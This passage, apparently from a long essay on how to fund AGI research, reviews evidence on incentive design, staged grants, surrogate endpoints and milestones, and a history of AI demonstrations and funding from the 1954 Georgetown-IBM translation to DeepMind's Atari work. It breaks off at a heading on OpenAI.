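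Depending on their group, players received a fixed wage, half of their profits from all 20 rounds, or half of their profits from the last ten rounds only. Two more groups were also paid half of their profits from the last ten rounds, but their game would end halfway if they had earned less than 800 units of the experiment's currency by then. One of these two groups would receive 250 units as compensation if the game ended early.

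| Payment | First ten rounds spent outside the business district | Players at the school in the final round |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 60% | 60% |
| Share of all profits | 51% | 40% |
| Share of profits from the last ten rounds | 82% | 80% |
| Last ten rounds, with threat of stopping | 47% | 45% |
| Last ten rounds, with threat and compensation | 59% | 65% |

The final column leaves out players whose game ended early, who made up 18% of the group under threat and 27% of the group with compensation. The group paid only for profits in the second half of the game also had the highest average profit over the whole game, at 111 per round, compared with 102 for the group on a fixed wage and 96 for the group paid a share of all profits.

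Combining tolerance for early failure with a later reward worked best, as Manso's model predicts. Freedom to fail wasn't enough on its own. Players on a fixed wage could explore without losing anything, but they spent about 24 seconds on each decision, compared with about 30 for players who shared in profits, and they kept poorer notes.

The threat of stopping removed most of the benefit. Players told Ederer and Manso that it had forced them to concentrate on the business district. But Ederer and Manso note that this result depends crucially on the threshold, which they had set so that players could reach it without exploring. If players could have earned the required 800 units only at the school, the threat might have encouraged them to move there.

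This detail matters for AGI. Goertzel and Wigmore worried that a narrow program would beat an unfinished general system on most tests of partial progress. As with the 800-unit threshold, a team can reach such a milestone more safely by improving what it already has. A test with unfamiliar tasks is less likely to encourage teams to improve existing methods, provided that those methods fail it.

The effects are unlikely to be the same size in AGI research. A session lasted about an hour, players earned $24 on average, and a better location certainly existed. An AGI researcher who leaves a working method may spend ten years looking for a better one that doesn't exist.

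### Scientists with longer horizons

In 1980, the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to support three projects. Its reviewers liked two and advised him to drop the third, an attempt to change chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put almost all his effort into the third anyway. It worked within four years, the NIH renewed his grant, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the work. Capecchi later wrote that his funding would have ended abruptly if he had not produced strong data in time.

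People are less likely to hear about researchers who took similar gambles and lost their funding, so a single success is weak evidence about the policy. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso made a more systematic comparison in *Incentives and Creativity* (2009). They followed 73 scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a non-profit research funder, appointed between 1993 and 1995. HHMI typically supported its scientists for five years, let them change direction, and gave them two years of reduced funding if it decided not to renew. The standard NIH grant lasted three to five years and paid for a specific project with defined deliverables.

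The comparison group was 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes and relied mainly on the NIH. Azoulay and colleagues gave more weight to those who most resembled the HHMI scientists before the HHMI appointments, then compared how each group's output changed. They estimate that HHMI appointment increased the number of papers scientists published by 39%, and the number of papers among the most cited 1% in their field and year by 97%. HHMI scientists also published 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before, as one would expect if they were taking more risks. Their topics also changed more.

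HHMI still reviewed its scientists, ending about 15% of appointments after the first term and 28% of the remainder after the second. Past achievements influenced the second decision much more than the first, so scientists had time to fail before results counted heavily against them. Their output was similar to the comparison group's for about three years after appointment and moved ahead only after four or five, so a funder who judged the programme at year three would have seen no benefit.

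The main weakness of this evidence is that HHMI chose its scientists. Its judges may have been good at spotting people about to do original work, and statistical matching cannot fully correct for that. The blog Nintil calls the effect "huge, perhaps too good to be true" and doubts that the model would scale beyond a narrow elite. HHMI scientists also had bigger budgets, and per dollar they published no more papers than NIH-funded scientists. The change in topics is harder to explain by money alone, so the evidence that long horizons change the direction of research seems stronger than the evidence that they make it more productive.

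Some evidence suggests a similar effect in startups, which are closer to most AGI projects. Azoulay and colleagues cite work by Xuan Tian and Tracy Wang, who found that companies with more failure-tolerant venture investors were later more innovative. Tolerant investors may also pick more innovative companies in the first place, so this is suggestive at best.

Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, examined whether the NIH was less likely to renew riskier grants, using data on 103,164 grant periods between 1980 and 2015. They measured risk in four ways: whether the work had extreme results, good or bad; disrupted earlier research instead of building on it; departed from the scientist's previous work; or differed from what others in the field were doing. On every measure, the NIH renewed the riskiest tenth of grants less often than the safest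 tenth. The gap in renewal rates was 11.1 percentage points for disruptive work and 4.0 points for work that differed from the rest of the field.

Research on novel topics was renewed at higher rates, but the penalty for risk was larger within novel areas and for inexperienced scientists. If AGI funders behave the same way, a fashionable new topic could attract plenty of money while the riskiest approaches to it struggled to get funded.

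Azoulay and Greenblatt measured risk from what the grants produced, so part of the penalty may be a sensible response to failure. They accept that tougher scrutiny of risky work is "not entirely misplaced". But among the grants that the NIH renewed, the riskier ones later produced papers that patents cited more often, which suggests that reviewers may have been too strict. The data also cover only projects that had already won a first grant, and scientists may avoid proposing their riskiest ideas. In a 2021 survey that Azoulay and Greenblatt cite, 78% of scientists funded by Fast Grants, a rapid funding programme, said they would change their research significantly if funding agencies constrained them less. These answers are only stated intentions, but they are consistent with how the HHMI scientists behaved.

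### Cancer trials and the value of a trusted early measure

Companies may avoid research that takes a long time to show results even when nobody sets them a milestone. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) studied this with cancer trials. Regulators usually want evidence that a cancer drug helps patients live longer, so a trial takes longer when patients survive longer. A company paid for a three-year trial for advanced prostate cancer, while the US government's National Cancer Institute paid for an 18-year trial for early prostate cancer.

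The same pattern appears in the trials from 1973 to 2011. About 10% of patients whose cancer had spread to distant parts of the body lived for five years, and researchers ran nearly 12,000 trials for such patients. About 70% of patients with localised cancer lived that long, but researchers ran only about 6,000 trials for them. Only around 500 trials tested ways to prevent cancer. Adjusting for the number of patients made little difference.

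Early cancers might just be harder to study, or companies might see less demand for the drugs. Budish and colleagues checked this by looking at blood cancers, because regulators accept a surrogate endpoint for many of them, meaning an early measure that stands in for the result people care about. In leukaemia, doctors can count blood cells and examine bone marrow to see whether a drug is working, without waiting to see how long patients live.

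Blood cancers with longer survival did not have fewer trials. Blood cancers had about 112% more trials than other cancers with similar survival rates. The two groups had similar numbers of trials when patients had only a short time to live, as one would expect, because the surrogate saved little time in those cases. Budish and colleagues estimate that shortening the wait for a product by one year raises research investment by between 7% and 23%.

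This is some of the best evidence for milestones. A trusted early measure seems to have drawn companies into long-term research they would otherwise have avoided. If AGI research had an early measure as reliable as blood counts are in leukaemia, funders could support a twenty-year programme without waiting twenty years to learn whether it was working.

Impatience may explain some of the avoidance of long trials. Everyone prefers quick results, other things being equal, and public funders also ran fewer trials where patients survived longer. The pattern was stronger for companies, and public funders paid for nearly all of the roughly 120 trials that lasted more than 20 years and had a known sponsor. Patents could also explain this difference. Drug companies usually file a patent before they begin trials, and a US patent lasts 20 years, so a long trial uses up the time in which they can sell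 without competition. Budish and colleagues could not separate this effect from impatience. AGI companies rely much less on a single patent for a single product, so the size of the distortion in cancer research is weak evidence of its size in AGI research.

Surrogates outside blood cancer have a worse record. *Randomized Controlled Trials in Lung, Gastrointestinal, and Breast Cancers* reports that only a third of trials in those cancers used overall survival as their main measure. Many use progression-free survival, the time before the disease gets worse, which often fails to predict how long patients live. According to *Analysis of the characteristics and the degree of pragmatism*, cancer trials have used surrogates more as research has become more commercial, although most surrogates have not been validated as predictors of survival or quality of life.

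Company-funded trials also report especially good results on surrogate endpoints. *The association of funding source on effect size in randomized controlled trials* compares results using odds ratios, where 1 means a treatment made no difference and higher numbers mean better results. On surrogate endpoints, drug trials with for-profit funding had an average odds ratio of 4.10, compared with 1.66 for those with non-profit funding. On clinical endpoints, which measure outcomes that matter directly to patients, there was no difference between funding sources. Companies may be choosing surrogates that make their drugs look better, though they may also be testing different kinds of drugs.

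An AGI benchmark is in effect a surrogate endpoint. No AGI project has been completed, so researchers can't check whether benchmark scores predict success, which makes the benchmark more like the doubtful surrogates than like the blood count.

### Companies that don't stop

Funders also lose money when a team continues a project it should have dropped. Suppose a company's only drug has a 10% chance of passing its next trial, the trial costs 20, and passing would be worth 150. The company should expect to lose 5 by running the trial. But if dropping the drug would close the company, and the managers value their jobs at 10, they will want to run the trial anyway.

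Guedj and Scharfstein (2004), in *Organizational Scope and Investment*, looked for this behaviour in 235 cancer drugs that entered human trials between 1990 and 2002. Drugs go through three phases of trials, each usually costing more than the last. Guedj and Scharfstein compared established companies with young ones that had not yet brought a drug to market and typically had only one or two in development.

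The young companies moved 61.4% of their drugs from Phase I to Phase II within two years, compared with 45.3% for established companies. But tumours shrank in only 6% of patients in the young companies' Phase II trials, compared with 12% in the established companies' trials. Within three years, 13.6% of the young companies' Phase II drugs reached Phase III, compared with 34.9% for established companies.

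Inexperience could explain some of this, since established companies may have learned how to choose drugs and run trials, but young companies also behaved differently depending on how much cash they had. Those with a lot of cash moved 75.6% of their drugs into Phase II, and only one of the 31 drugs they tested there reached Phase III. Those with little cash were only slightly more likely than established companies to move a drug forward. Guedj and Scharfstein think this is because a company short of money has to persuade outside investors to pay for the next trial, and investors will refuse if the drug looks weak.

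That is a strong argument for staged funding. It also suggests that giving a small AGI laboratory ten years of funding upfront is risky, because a team with one big idea has the same reasons to keep going as a company with one drug. Its members' expertise and reputations are tied to the idea, and they may believe it's about to work. A large AI company with several research programmes can move people between them, so its managers have less to lose by ending one.

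But the comparison has limits. Companies don't receive cash at random, and those with the most exciting stories may have raised the most. Drug investors also have standard evidence, such as the share of patients whose tumours shrank. An AGI laboratory that runs short of money has to persuade its investors too, but they may have nothing better than a demonstration to judge by.

### Paying for a prototype before it exists

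Milestones can also bring in money for work that investors would otherwise ignore. In *Financing Innovation* (2017), the economist Sabrina Howell studied US Department of Energy grants to small companies. The department offered a first grant of about $150,000, which companies often used to build or test a prototype, and winners could later compete for about $1 million. Because officials ranked the applicants in each competition, Howell could compare companies just above the cut-off with those just below it, which should have been very similar.

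Winning the first grant roughly doubled a company's chance of later raising venture capital, from about 10% to 19%. It also led to more patents and revenue, and it helped most where companies had the most trouble raising money. Howell concluded that the grants worked by paying for prototypes, which reduced investors' uncertainty about the technology. She found little evidence that investors treated the award itself as a sign of a company's quality. The larger second grant had no clear effect on later venture funding.

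The department paid for this work in advance, whereas the US fusion programme pays only once a company has reached a milestone. The difference matters because a team with no money cannot build the prototype that would attract funding. Howell's result is more convincing than most of the evidence on either side because the comparison is so close. It applies best to AGI projects where a cheap prototype can reduce the main uncertainty, such as whether a new training method works at all on a small model. If a system shows little until most of its parts are in place, $150,000 will pay for only a few of them and probably won't produce a persuasive result.

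The grants also leave open what a funder should do when a project misses its target. ARPA-E, a US agency that supports high-risk energy research, lets its programme directors change the target, a practice Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney described in *Know When to Fold 'Em* (2020). Directors agree on technical milestones with each team and review progress regularly. They can then rewrite the milestones, change the budget or timetable, or end the project early, so a missed milestone is a reason to reconsider the plan but need not end the project.

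This is close to what Manso's model recommends, since the researchers get frequent feedback and can continue after an early failure. But Goldstein and Kearney described how the agency manages projects and did not compare them with similar projects under fixed milestones, so we can't tell from their work whether the flexibility produced better technology.

It also depends on directors who understand the research well enough to tell a sensible change of plan from an excuse. Goertzel and Wigmore accepted that people who believe in a particular approach to AGI can measure progress within it, so an AGI funder could hire such people as directors. But they might also be the least willing to end a project, and a non-expert funder would have trouble knowing when to overrule them.

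## What did dependence on demonstrations do to AI research before 2012?

Before the field of AI had a name, funders with little technical knowledge were already judging it by its demonstrations. On 7 January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University invited journalists to IBM's headquarters in New York to watch a computer translate Russian into English. The New York Times ran the story on its front page the next day.

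### The Georgetown-IBM translation demonstration

The idea came from Léon Dostert, who had set up the interpreting system at the Nuremberg trials and now ran Georgetown's language institute. Hutchins (2004) writes in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* that Dostert went to the first conference on machine translation in 1952 as a sceptic and came back an enthusiast. He decided that the field needed a practical experiment, and chose Russian because US officials worried about how little they knew of Soviet activities.

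The system had six rules and a vocabulary of 250 word stems and endings. Each dictionary entry gave at most two English equivalents, with number codes that helped the program choose between them. For instance, the program translated the stem "ugl-" as "coal" or "angle" depending on a code on the ending that followed. Another rule swapped two neighbouring words. An operator who knew no Russian typed in the sentences, and the machine printed fluent English such as "We transmit thoughts by means of speech".

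Most of the 60 or so sentences were about organic chemistry and followed a few fixed patterns, so the same rules could have handled more sentences like them with a bigger dictionary. About 20 were on other subjects, and the team had designed dictionary entries and codes specially for those. Journalists mostly quoted from these 20. The set included no negative sentences or questions. The program produced the translations itself, but they were fluent because the team had picked sentences it could translate fluently. One newspaper quoted Dostert as saying that machines might be translating important kinds of text in "five, perhaps three, years".

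Hutchins thinks that Dostert's more important aim was to attract research money, and that he succeeded. But Georgetown received no official support until June 1956, more than two years after the demonstration. By then Soviet researchers had their own system, modelled partly on the American one. The first grant, of $100,000, came through the National Science Foundation, but *Government Support of Machine-Translation Research* (National Academies, 1966) lists $65,000 of it as CIA money, and Dostert was a good friend of the CIA's director. Georgetown eventually received about $1.7 million. Soviet competition and Dostert's friendship with the director may have done as much to bring in the money as the demonstration did.

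Once they had funding, the Georgetown researchers studied the 1954 method for a few months and abandoned it. Dostert then let four groups compete using different methods. The demonstration doesn't seem to have tied them to a bad method, but it raised expectations, which caused trouble later.

In 1964 the agencies paying for translation research set up a committee, ALPAC, under John Pierce of Bell Laboratories. *The Present State of Machine Translation* (National Academies, 1966), a chapter of its report, describes a test in which people who read physics papers in unedited machine translation were 21% slower and had 29% lower comprehension than people who read human translations. The committee also printed recent machine output beside sentences from 1954, noted that the older sentences were more readable, and called the early results "deceptively encouraging".

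Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, considers this comparison a major flaw, because the later systems were translating text that nobody had prepared for them. It made ten years of work on a much harder problem look like a decline. A carefully selected demonstration can therefore mislead funders about how close the goal is, and then give them an unfair standard for judging later work. A system with a vocabulary of 250 words meets few of the ambiguities that it would meet with 20,000. Pierce himself concluded that small experiments with language had been "seriously deceptive", and urged the National Science Foundation to fund research on a larger scale.

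Nelson (1967) reported in Science that US agencies had already been growing pessimistic about machine translation and cutting funds for four or five years before the ALPAC report, which is often blamed for ending US funding of the field for about 20 years. The decline was uneven in the National Academies' figures. Air Force spending fell from $1.5 million in 1959 to $561,000 in 1962, but jumped to about $2 million in 1964 before falling again. Georgetown received nothing after 1963. The committee also found no shortage of human translators. One government service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in an average month, so even a much better system would have met little demand.

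### Shakey, Freddy and the Lighthill report

Robots were the most visible AI projects of the years that followed. Between 1966 and 1972, researchers at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in California built Shakey, a wheeled robot with a camera and a link to a computer. DARPA, the US Defense Department's advanced research agency, funded the work. Given a goal such as pushing a block into another room, Shakey planned a series of actions and carried them out in rooms that SRI had furnished with plain, easily recognised objects. At the University of Edinburgh, Donald Michie's group built Freddy, which had a camera and a mechanical hand and learned to assemble a toy car from a heap of parts.

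Some researchers were promising far more than this. In 1972, scientists wrote to the mathematician James Lighthill that an all-purpose intelligence might be possible in the 1980s, and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. Lighthill was reviewing the field for Britain's Science Research Council, which was receiving more and more applications for AI research. He had no background in AI and spent two months on the review. His survey appeared with several replies in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

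Lighthill divided AI into three parts. He approved of advanced automation, such as machines that read printed characters, and of computer models of the brain and mind. He criticized the work between them, which he called "Building Robots", a phrase he applied to any program or device that mimicked human abilities without doing a useful job. He thought this work was justified mainly by whatever it contributed to automation and brain research, and he suspected that part of its appeal was the public's old fascination with artificial people. He also thought computer manufacturers had paid for chess programs because a spectacular win would help them sell computers.

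Lighthill's main technical objection was the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gets bigger. If a robot has ten possible actions at each step, there are 100,000 possible five-step plans and 10 billion ten-step plans. Programs could handle this only when people gave them a great deal of knowledge about a particular task, and Lighthill saw no sign that this would lead to a general system. Physical robots also needed large amounts of computer time just to tell simple objects apart, and he compared their hand-eye coordination to that of an octopus.

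Lighthill reported that many theorists had therefore concluded that research on robot reasoning didn't need a robot. They could give a program statements about where the blocks were instead of using a camera. The work that impressed him most, Terry Winograd's program at MIT, took this approach. It discussed and rearranged blocks on an imaginary table, following typed instructions in English. Lighthill called Winograd's thesis a pleasure to read, but expected the combinatorial explosion to defeat any attempt to extend the method to a much wider world.

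Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, replied that the middle category was basic research with its own aim of finding general principles of intelligent behaviour. He argued that automation and brain modelling would suffer without the ideas and trained people it supplied, but conceded that much of the British work was about seven years behind the leading American laboratories. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, mostly sided with Lighthill, but named one general principle that the field had found, the Hart-Nilsson-Raphael theorem. It shows that a certain method of searching for a route will find the shortest one, as long as it never overestimates the distance left to go. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael were working on the robot Shakey at SRI, and their theorem was one of the project's most lasting products, though nobody could have seen it by watching the robot push blocks.

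Michie defended the field in the same volume and again, alongside John McCarthy of Stanford, in a televised debate in June 1973. In his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, McCarthy complained that Lighthill's scheme had no place for AI's main scientific activity, the study of how to represent information and solve problems, whatever the application. But he thought some of the criticism was deserved, because much AI work had what he called the "look ma, no hands" disease. Researchers made a computer do something new and published the fact, often without clearly explaining how the program worked. He saw the opposite fault in researchers who avoided demonstrations and studied only what they could already express mathematically, which had produced good theorems with little relevance to AI.

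According to the introduction to its online edition, Lighthill's report caused a massive loss of confidence in AI among British academics and at the research council, and the loss lasted almost a decade. The council may have wanted a result like that. Edinburgh was pressing for an expensive American computer, and the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) mentions the council's worries about cost. In *What is science for?*, the historian Jon Agar (2020) found that the council had given Lighthill some direction before he began. So the robots' poor performance gave the council a reason to cut funding, but it may not have been the only reason.

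### A target for speech recognition

Unlike the Georgetown team, researchers in DARPA's Speech Understanding Research programme, which ran from 1971 to 1976, knew from the start what would count as success. A system had to handle connected speech with a vocabulary of 1,000 words and misunderstand fewer than 10% of sentences. Tests could use cooperative speakers, a quiet room and a narrow subject.

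Harpy, a system from Carnegie Mellon University, met the target in 1976 with 1,011 words and an error rate of about 5%. Its designers wrote a restrictive grammar and turned every sentence it allowed into paths through one large network of sounds. As a person spoke, Harpy followed the paths that matched best and dropped the rest. This was practical because the grammar allowed only a limited choice of words at each point. Hearsay-II, a more ambitious design from the same university, did less well on the test. It had separate parts for sounds, words and grammar, and each part could use the others' tentative results.

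DARPA did not fund the follow-on programme that researchers had hoped for. Harpy was slow, and people could use it only if they kept to its artificial grammar. DARPA seems to have wanted something closer to a system that military staff could talk to naturally. Pierce had also damaged the field's reputation with a scathing letter in 1969, which compared its appeal to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, say that his criticism largely ended interest in funding this kind of language research from 1970 to 1986, apart from the programme that produced Harpy.

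The target was clear enough to show whether the researchers had done what they promised, but it left out much of what DARPA cared about. Harpy, which borrowed from an earlier statistical system called Dragon, beat designs that relied more on hand-written knowledge. DARPA made little use of this result for a decade. When it returned to speech research in the 1980s, the field also moved toward statistical methods.

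### The Autonomous Land Vehicle

In October 1983, DARPA began its Strategic Computing programme, a plan to spend about $1 billion on advanced computing. It was partly a response to Japan's Fifth Generation project, which aimed to build supercomputers for AI. One of the most visible parts of DARPA's programme was the Autonomous Land Vehicle, a large truck meant to follow a road, then avoid obstacles, and eventually cross open country, with public runs along the way.

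Lockheed Martin, whose predecessor Martin Marietta was the main contractor, says the team built the vehicle in nine months. It carried six racks of computers and steered using images from a camera on the roof. Its first public run was in 1985, when it followed about a kilometre of road at around 3 km/h.

A public demonstration on a fixed date gives engineers a strong reason to choose whatever will work on that road on that day. One of Martin Marietta's methods for finding the road subtracted the blue in each camera image from the red, which separated the pavement from the redder dirt beside it. This was fast enough for the computers of the time and suited the test site near Denver, but it was much less likely to work on a road with different soil or heavy shadows. A general method for understanding road scenes would have been more useful in the long run, but it might not have been ready for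 the demonstration.

One possible remedy is to have different teams handle research and demonstrations. Leighty and Lane describe a partnership in which DARPA's programme developed the key technologies for autonomous navigation, and an Army programme combined them with other technologies to give demonstrations to future users. Researchers could then pursue a method that wasn't ready to show. The arrangement makes sense, but we can't tell from its existence how well it protected them.

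DARPA ended the project in the late 1980s without the military vehicle it wanted. Work on self-driving continued at Carnegie Mellon and elsewhere, and Lockheed Martin says its engineers later moved their software to smaller computers that could be used to convert existing military vehicles. This is a contractor's account of its own work, but it is consistent with the vehicle having been fairly useful for testing ideas, even though it was disappointing as a product.

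### Other reasons for the cuts

Defence policy also affected AI funding. In 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which barred the Defense Department from funding research without a direct link to a military function. This would have put pressure on basic AI research even if every demonstration had gone well. But DARPA protected its favourite laboratories. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford researcher whom Koch and Peterson quote, recalled that researchers knew almost nothing about the military, so DARPA's staff wrote the military justifications for them.

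For years these laboratories hardly needed milestones. J. C. R. Licklider, an early DARPA manager, believed in funding people rather than projects, and in 1963 he gave MIT $2.2 million. Alex Roland and Philip Shiman's history of Strategic Computing describes managers who lacked the expertise to assess the work they paid for. Researchers avoided embarrassing one another in front of these managers, who therefore judged talks by "atmosphere, body language, perspiration, and nervousness". A confident speaker with a weak project could do well under this system, and a funder who abolished demonstrations might easily have ended up with the same system.

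Technical limits probably explain more of the disappointment than any funding method does. The computer used in 1954 could do about 2,000 multiplications a second. Nobody knew how to give a machine the everyday knowledge that translation needs, or how to handle the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities to search grows too fast as problems get larger. An honest test in 1954 would have lowered expectations, and the agencies might then have spent less, or spent the money on more basic research, but it would not have produced useful translation by 1966.

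The next collapse followed the same course with business customers. Expert systems, programs that apply if-then rules written by human experts, did well on narrow jobs such as assessing loans. Companies then sold them for much harder problems, including medical diagnosis, where they failed on any case that nobody had written a rule for. According to the speech researcher John Makhoul, the hype had made "AI" a dirty word by the late 1980s.

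### Shared tests replace demonstrations

DARPA wanted to return to speech recognition in 1985, but it had little money for the work and Pierce's criticism still affected the field. Koch and Peterson describe how a programme manager, Allen Sears, proposed a competition. Every team would try to transcribe the same recordings, which were new to them, and the team that got the most words right would win the grant. All teams had to share their methods. Charles Wayne, who had moved to DARPA from the National Security Agency, ran the first contest in 1987.

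Wayne's contests dealt with the problem that had made the Georgetown demonstration so misleading, which was that Dostert's team chose the sentences and built the system around them. Researchers in the contests didn't choose the recordings, and a manager who knew nothing about speech could still count the correct words. Church (2017), in *Emerging trends*, calls the approach "glamour-and-deceit-proof" and argues that no other sort of programme could have won funding in America at the time. But Mark Liberman, a linguist who had worked at Bell Laboratories, remembered a colleague complaining that working this way was like being back in first grade.

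The 1987 contest had two entrants. Carnegie Mellon's system used hand-written rules about language. The other, from the company BBN, used a hidden Markov model, which treats speech as a chain of unseen states, each likely to produce certain sounds. The program estimates the probabilities from many recordings, then searches for the words most likely to have produced a new recording. BBN won narrowly. Five more teams joined in 1988, and the statistical method won clearly.

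Many linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering". The models dated from the 1960s, but computers had been too slow and recordings too scarce to train them well. The contests settled the argument in two years, after theorists had failed to settle it for decades, even though they were scored by the number of correct words, a crude measure that ignores meaning. In *The Future of Computational Linguistics*, Church and Liberman (2021) describe the wider change as a turn from AI as applied logic back to the data-driven methods of the 1950s.

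Other fields adopted the idea quickly. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes how David Aha, then a graduate student, put a collection of datasets online for anyone to use. Researchers trained programs on one part of a dataset and ranked them by their results on the rest. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* points out that benchmarks had existed since the late 1950s but were dormant in the 1970s. It adds that statisticians would have kept the test data locked away, while machine learning researchers published it. Publishing it should have let people tune their programs to the test, as they sometimes do today, but on the whole the method worked.

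### Rapid progress and a narrower field

Koch and Peterson argue that benchmarking both enabled AI's rapid progress and left the field with a single dominant method. They interviewed 45 people, including DARPA managers and researchers from each period, and studied archives. They also searched for signs of five approaches in about 90,000 papers published in 14 leading AI venues between 1993 and 2018.

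A score lets researchers compare methods without agreeing on a theory of intelligence, and lets newcomers see what counts as an improvement. But when publication depends on beating the best score, the safest choice is to make a small improvement to the leading method. A scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that with more data and computing power "at least you are guaranteed" an improvement, while a breakthrough is unpredictable. In Manso's model, people also choose to improve known methods when their pay depends on early success.

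Benchmarks also changed what researchers reported. Early machine learning papers often included a learning curve, a graph of a program's accuracy as it saw more examples. A method that learned a lot from a few examples looked good on such a graph, even if another method eventually overtook it. Tables that gave only the final accuracy largely replaced these graphs, so researchers had less reason to work on learning from little data, even though people learn this way and a robot must too if it can't practise a task a million times.

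AI publishing changed sharply in 2013, the year after a neural network called AlexNet won the ImageNet image-recognition contest with an error rate more than ten percentage points below its nearest rival's. Papers on deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, multiplied, while the number of papers on other approaches stayed roughly flat. Koch and Peterson count that flat output as a decline because the field as a whole was growing so fast. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) repeats their claim that the older methods "faded away", but the flat output seems better evidence that new researchers chose deep learning than that existing researchers abandoned the older methods.

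The timing suggests that benchmarks alone didn't narrow the field. For about 25 years after Wayne's first contest, decision trees, Bayesian networks, support vector machines and neural networks all had supporters, and mathematical theories of learning flourished. Koch and Peterson accept this and think the narrowing also needed graphics chips, huge datasets and money from large technology companies. A later version of their paper, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, describes benchmarks and deep learning as reinforcing each other. Benchmarks rewarded accuracy, which large networks were unusually good at, and the networks were so hard to interpret that there were few other ways to judge them.

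A field may also converge on a method because the method is better. Benchmarks twice helped an unfashionable method beat the ones experts favoured, first in speech recognition and then in image recognition. AlexNet's design was close to that of a network Yann LeCun had built in 1989, but neural networks were out of favour in the early 2000s. Both methods won only once computers were powerful enough and datasets were large enough. They would probably have lost a contest held ten years earlier, and a funder who followed the scores would have dropped them. Such methods need support before they can win, and benchmark scores don't help funders decide which losing methods deserve it.

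Koch and Peterson think nobody can say whether the field would have done better by exploring more widely. But they suggest the best argument for its narrow approach is that it has brought AI closer to its original goal of general intelligence. The researchers who made this progress were mostly working on commercial tasks such as translation and speech, and had stopped trying to build a general mind.

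## How did DeepMind and OpenAI use game results to raise money?

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build AGI, when most AI researchers were working on narrow tasks. They had no product in mind and nothing to demonstrate. OpenAI's founders set out with the same goal in 2015. Both laboratories became famous for playing games and later received large sums from technology companies, but it is less clear how much of that money they received because of the games.

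### DeepMind before it had results

Blockworks' *Investor relations is shaping the future*, which draws on *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, describes one of the founders' first pitches. David Gammon, a private investor, was ready to invest, but only if they could also persuade his wife, an artist, and his three sons. Hassabis proposed to combine deep learning with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. A prominent AI researcher had told him the idea was "just nonsense", but the Gammons voted unanimously to invest.

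DeepMind could raise money without a milestone, but only on very expensive terms. Business Insider, citing The New York Times, reports that Hassabis spent a year preparing to talk to the investor Peter Thiel about chess because he knew Thiel loved the game. At a party at Thiel's house, he brought up the different strengths of the bishop and the knight, and Thiel agreed to meet the founders the next day. In December 2010, Thiel's firm, Founders Fund, paid about $2.3 million for nearly half of DeepMind, valuing the company at roughly $5 million.

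### What the Atari program did

By 2013 DeepMind was teaching programs to play old Atari video games. Mallaby thinks this was both good science and good marketing, because potential investors had grown up with the games and would find the results "instantly appealing". His judgement as a historian doesn't establish that Hassabis chose the games to please investors. Hassabis had been a chess prodigy and had run a video game studio. Games also suit reinforcement learning, since a program can practise cheaply and indefinitely, and the score measures its performance.

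DeepMind's December 2013 paper covered seven games. The program received the pixels on the screen, the score and a list of possible moves. A neural network used the last few frames to estimate how many points the program could expect from then on after each move. The program usually made the move with the highest estimate, but sometimes made a random one to find out what would happen. It then compared its estimate with the points it had just won plus its estimate for the next screen, and adjusted the network to reduce the difference. It stored its past moves and kept relearning from random samples of them, so that the last few seconds of play didn't dominate its learning.

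The program beat earlier methods on six of the games and an expert human player on three. The researchers used the same design and settings for every game, which was some evidence that the learning method was general. But they trained a separate network for each game, so the network trained on Breakout could not play Pong.

A stronger version of the program appeared in Nature in 2015. Walsh (2015), in *Google's Artificial Intelligence Masters Classic Atari Video Games*, was especially impressed that it started with no background knowledge about bats, balls or lasers. Yet according to PC Gamer's *Remember when OpenAI beat humans in Dota 2?*, it got 0% of the average human score on Montezuma's Revenge. Players of that game score no points until they have made a long series of correct moves, so the program learns almost nothing from random attempts. An investor who watched only Breakout would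 not have learned of this weakness.

### Did Atari sell DeepMind to Google?

DeepMind's Atari results were its main selling point when it tried to raise $65 million, but the round still almost failed. Founders Fund withdrew a promised $10 million, and DeepMind nearly missed payroll before Hassabis found a replacement. Thiel had invested before DeepMind had any results, but *Book review*, an online review of Mallaby's history, says he had come to find the company too expensive and too mainstream.

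After this scare, Hassabis went back to a recent email from Alan Eustace, a Google executive, who had written that Google's co-founder Larry Page had sent him Hassabis's name that morning. Page may have heard of DeepMind from Elon Musk, who owned a small stake and, according to the same review, had boasted about it to Page. Google's staff saw an Atari demonstration before the two sides agreed on a price. Google confirmed the purchase in January 2014. Reported prices range from $400 million to $650 million.

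Hassabis told Mallaby that he sold DeepMind because he was "fed up with scrambling around" for money and wanted Google's computers. There is less evidence about why Google bought it. Payne (2014), in *Google to buy artificial intelligence startup DeepMind*, quotes a news report, based on unnamed sources, that Google was largely buying talent. A book reviewer in The Spectator writes that DeepMind had not yet done anything of note, which seems unfair to the Atari work. Buying for talent is compatible with buying for results, since a good result is one of the few ways a buyer can recognise talent. The Atari demonstration probably helped, but this is an inference from the order of events.

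DeepMind kept working on games after Google began funding it, which suggests it hadn't chosen them only to attract investors. In 2016 its program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players. DeepMind's staff soon cost about $260 million a year, far more than its co-founder Demis Hassabis could have raised alone.

### OpenAI's need to look serious

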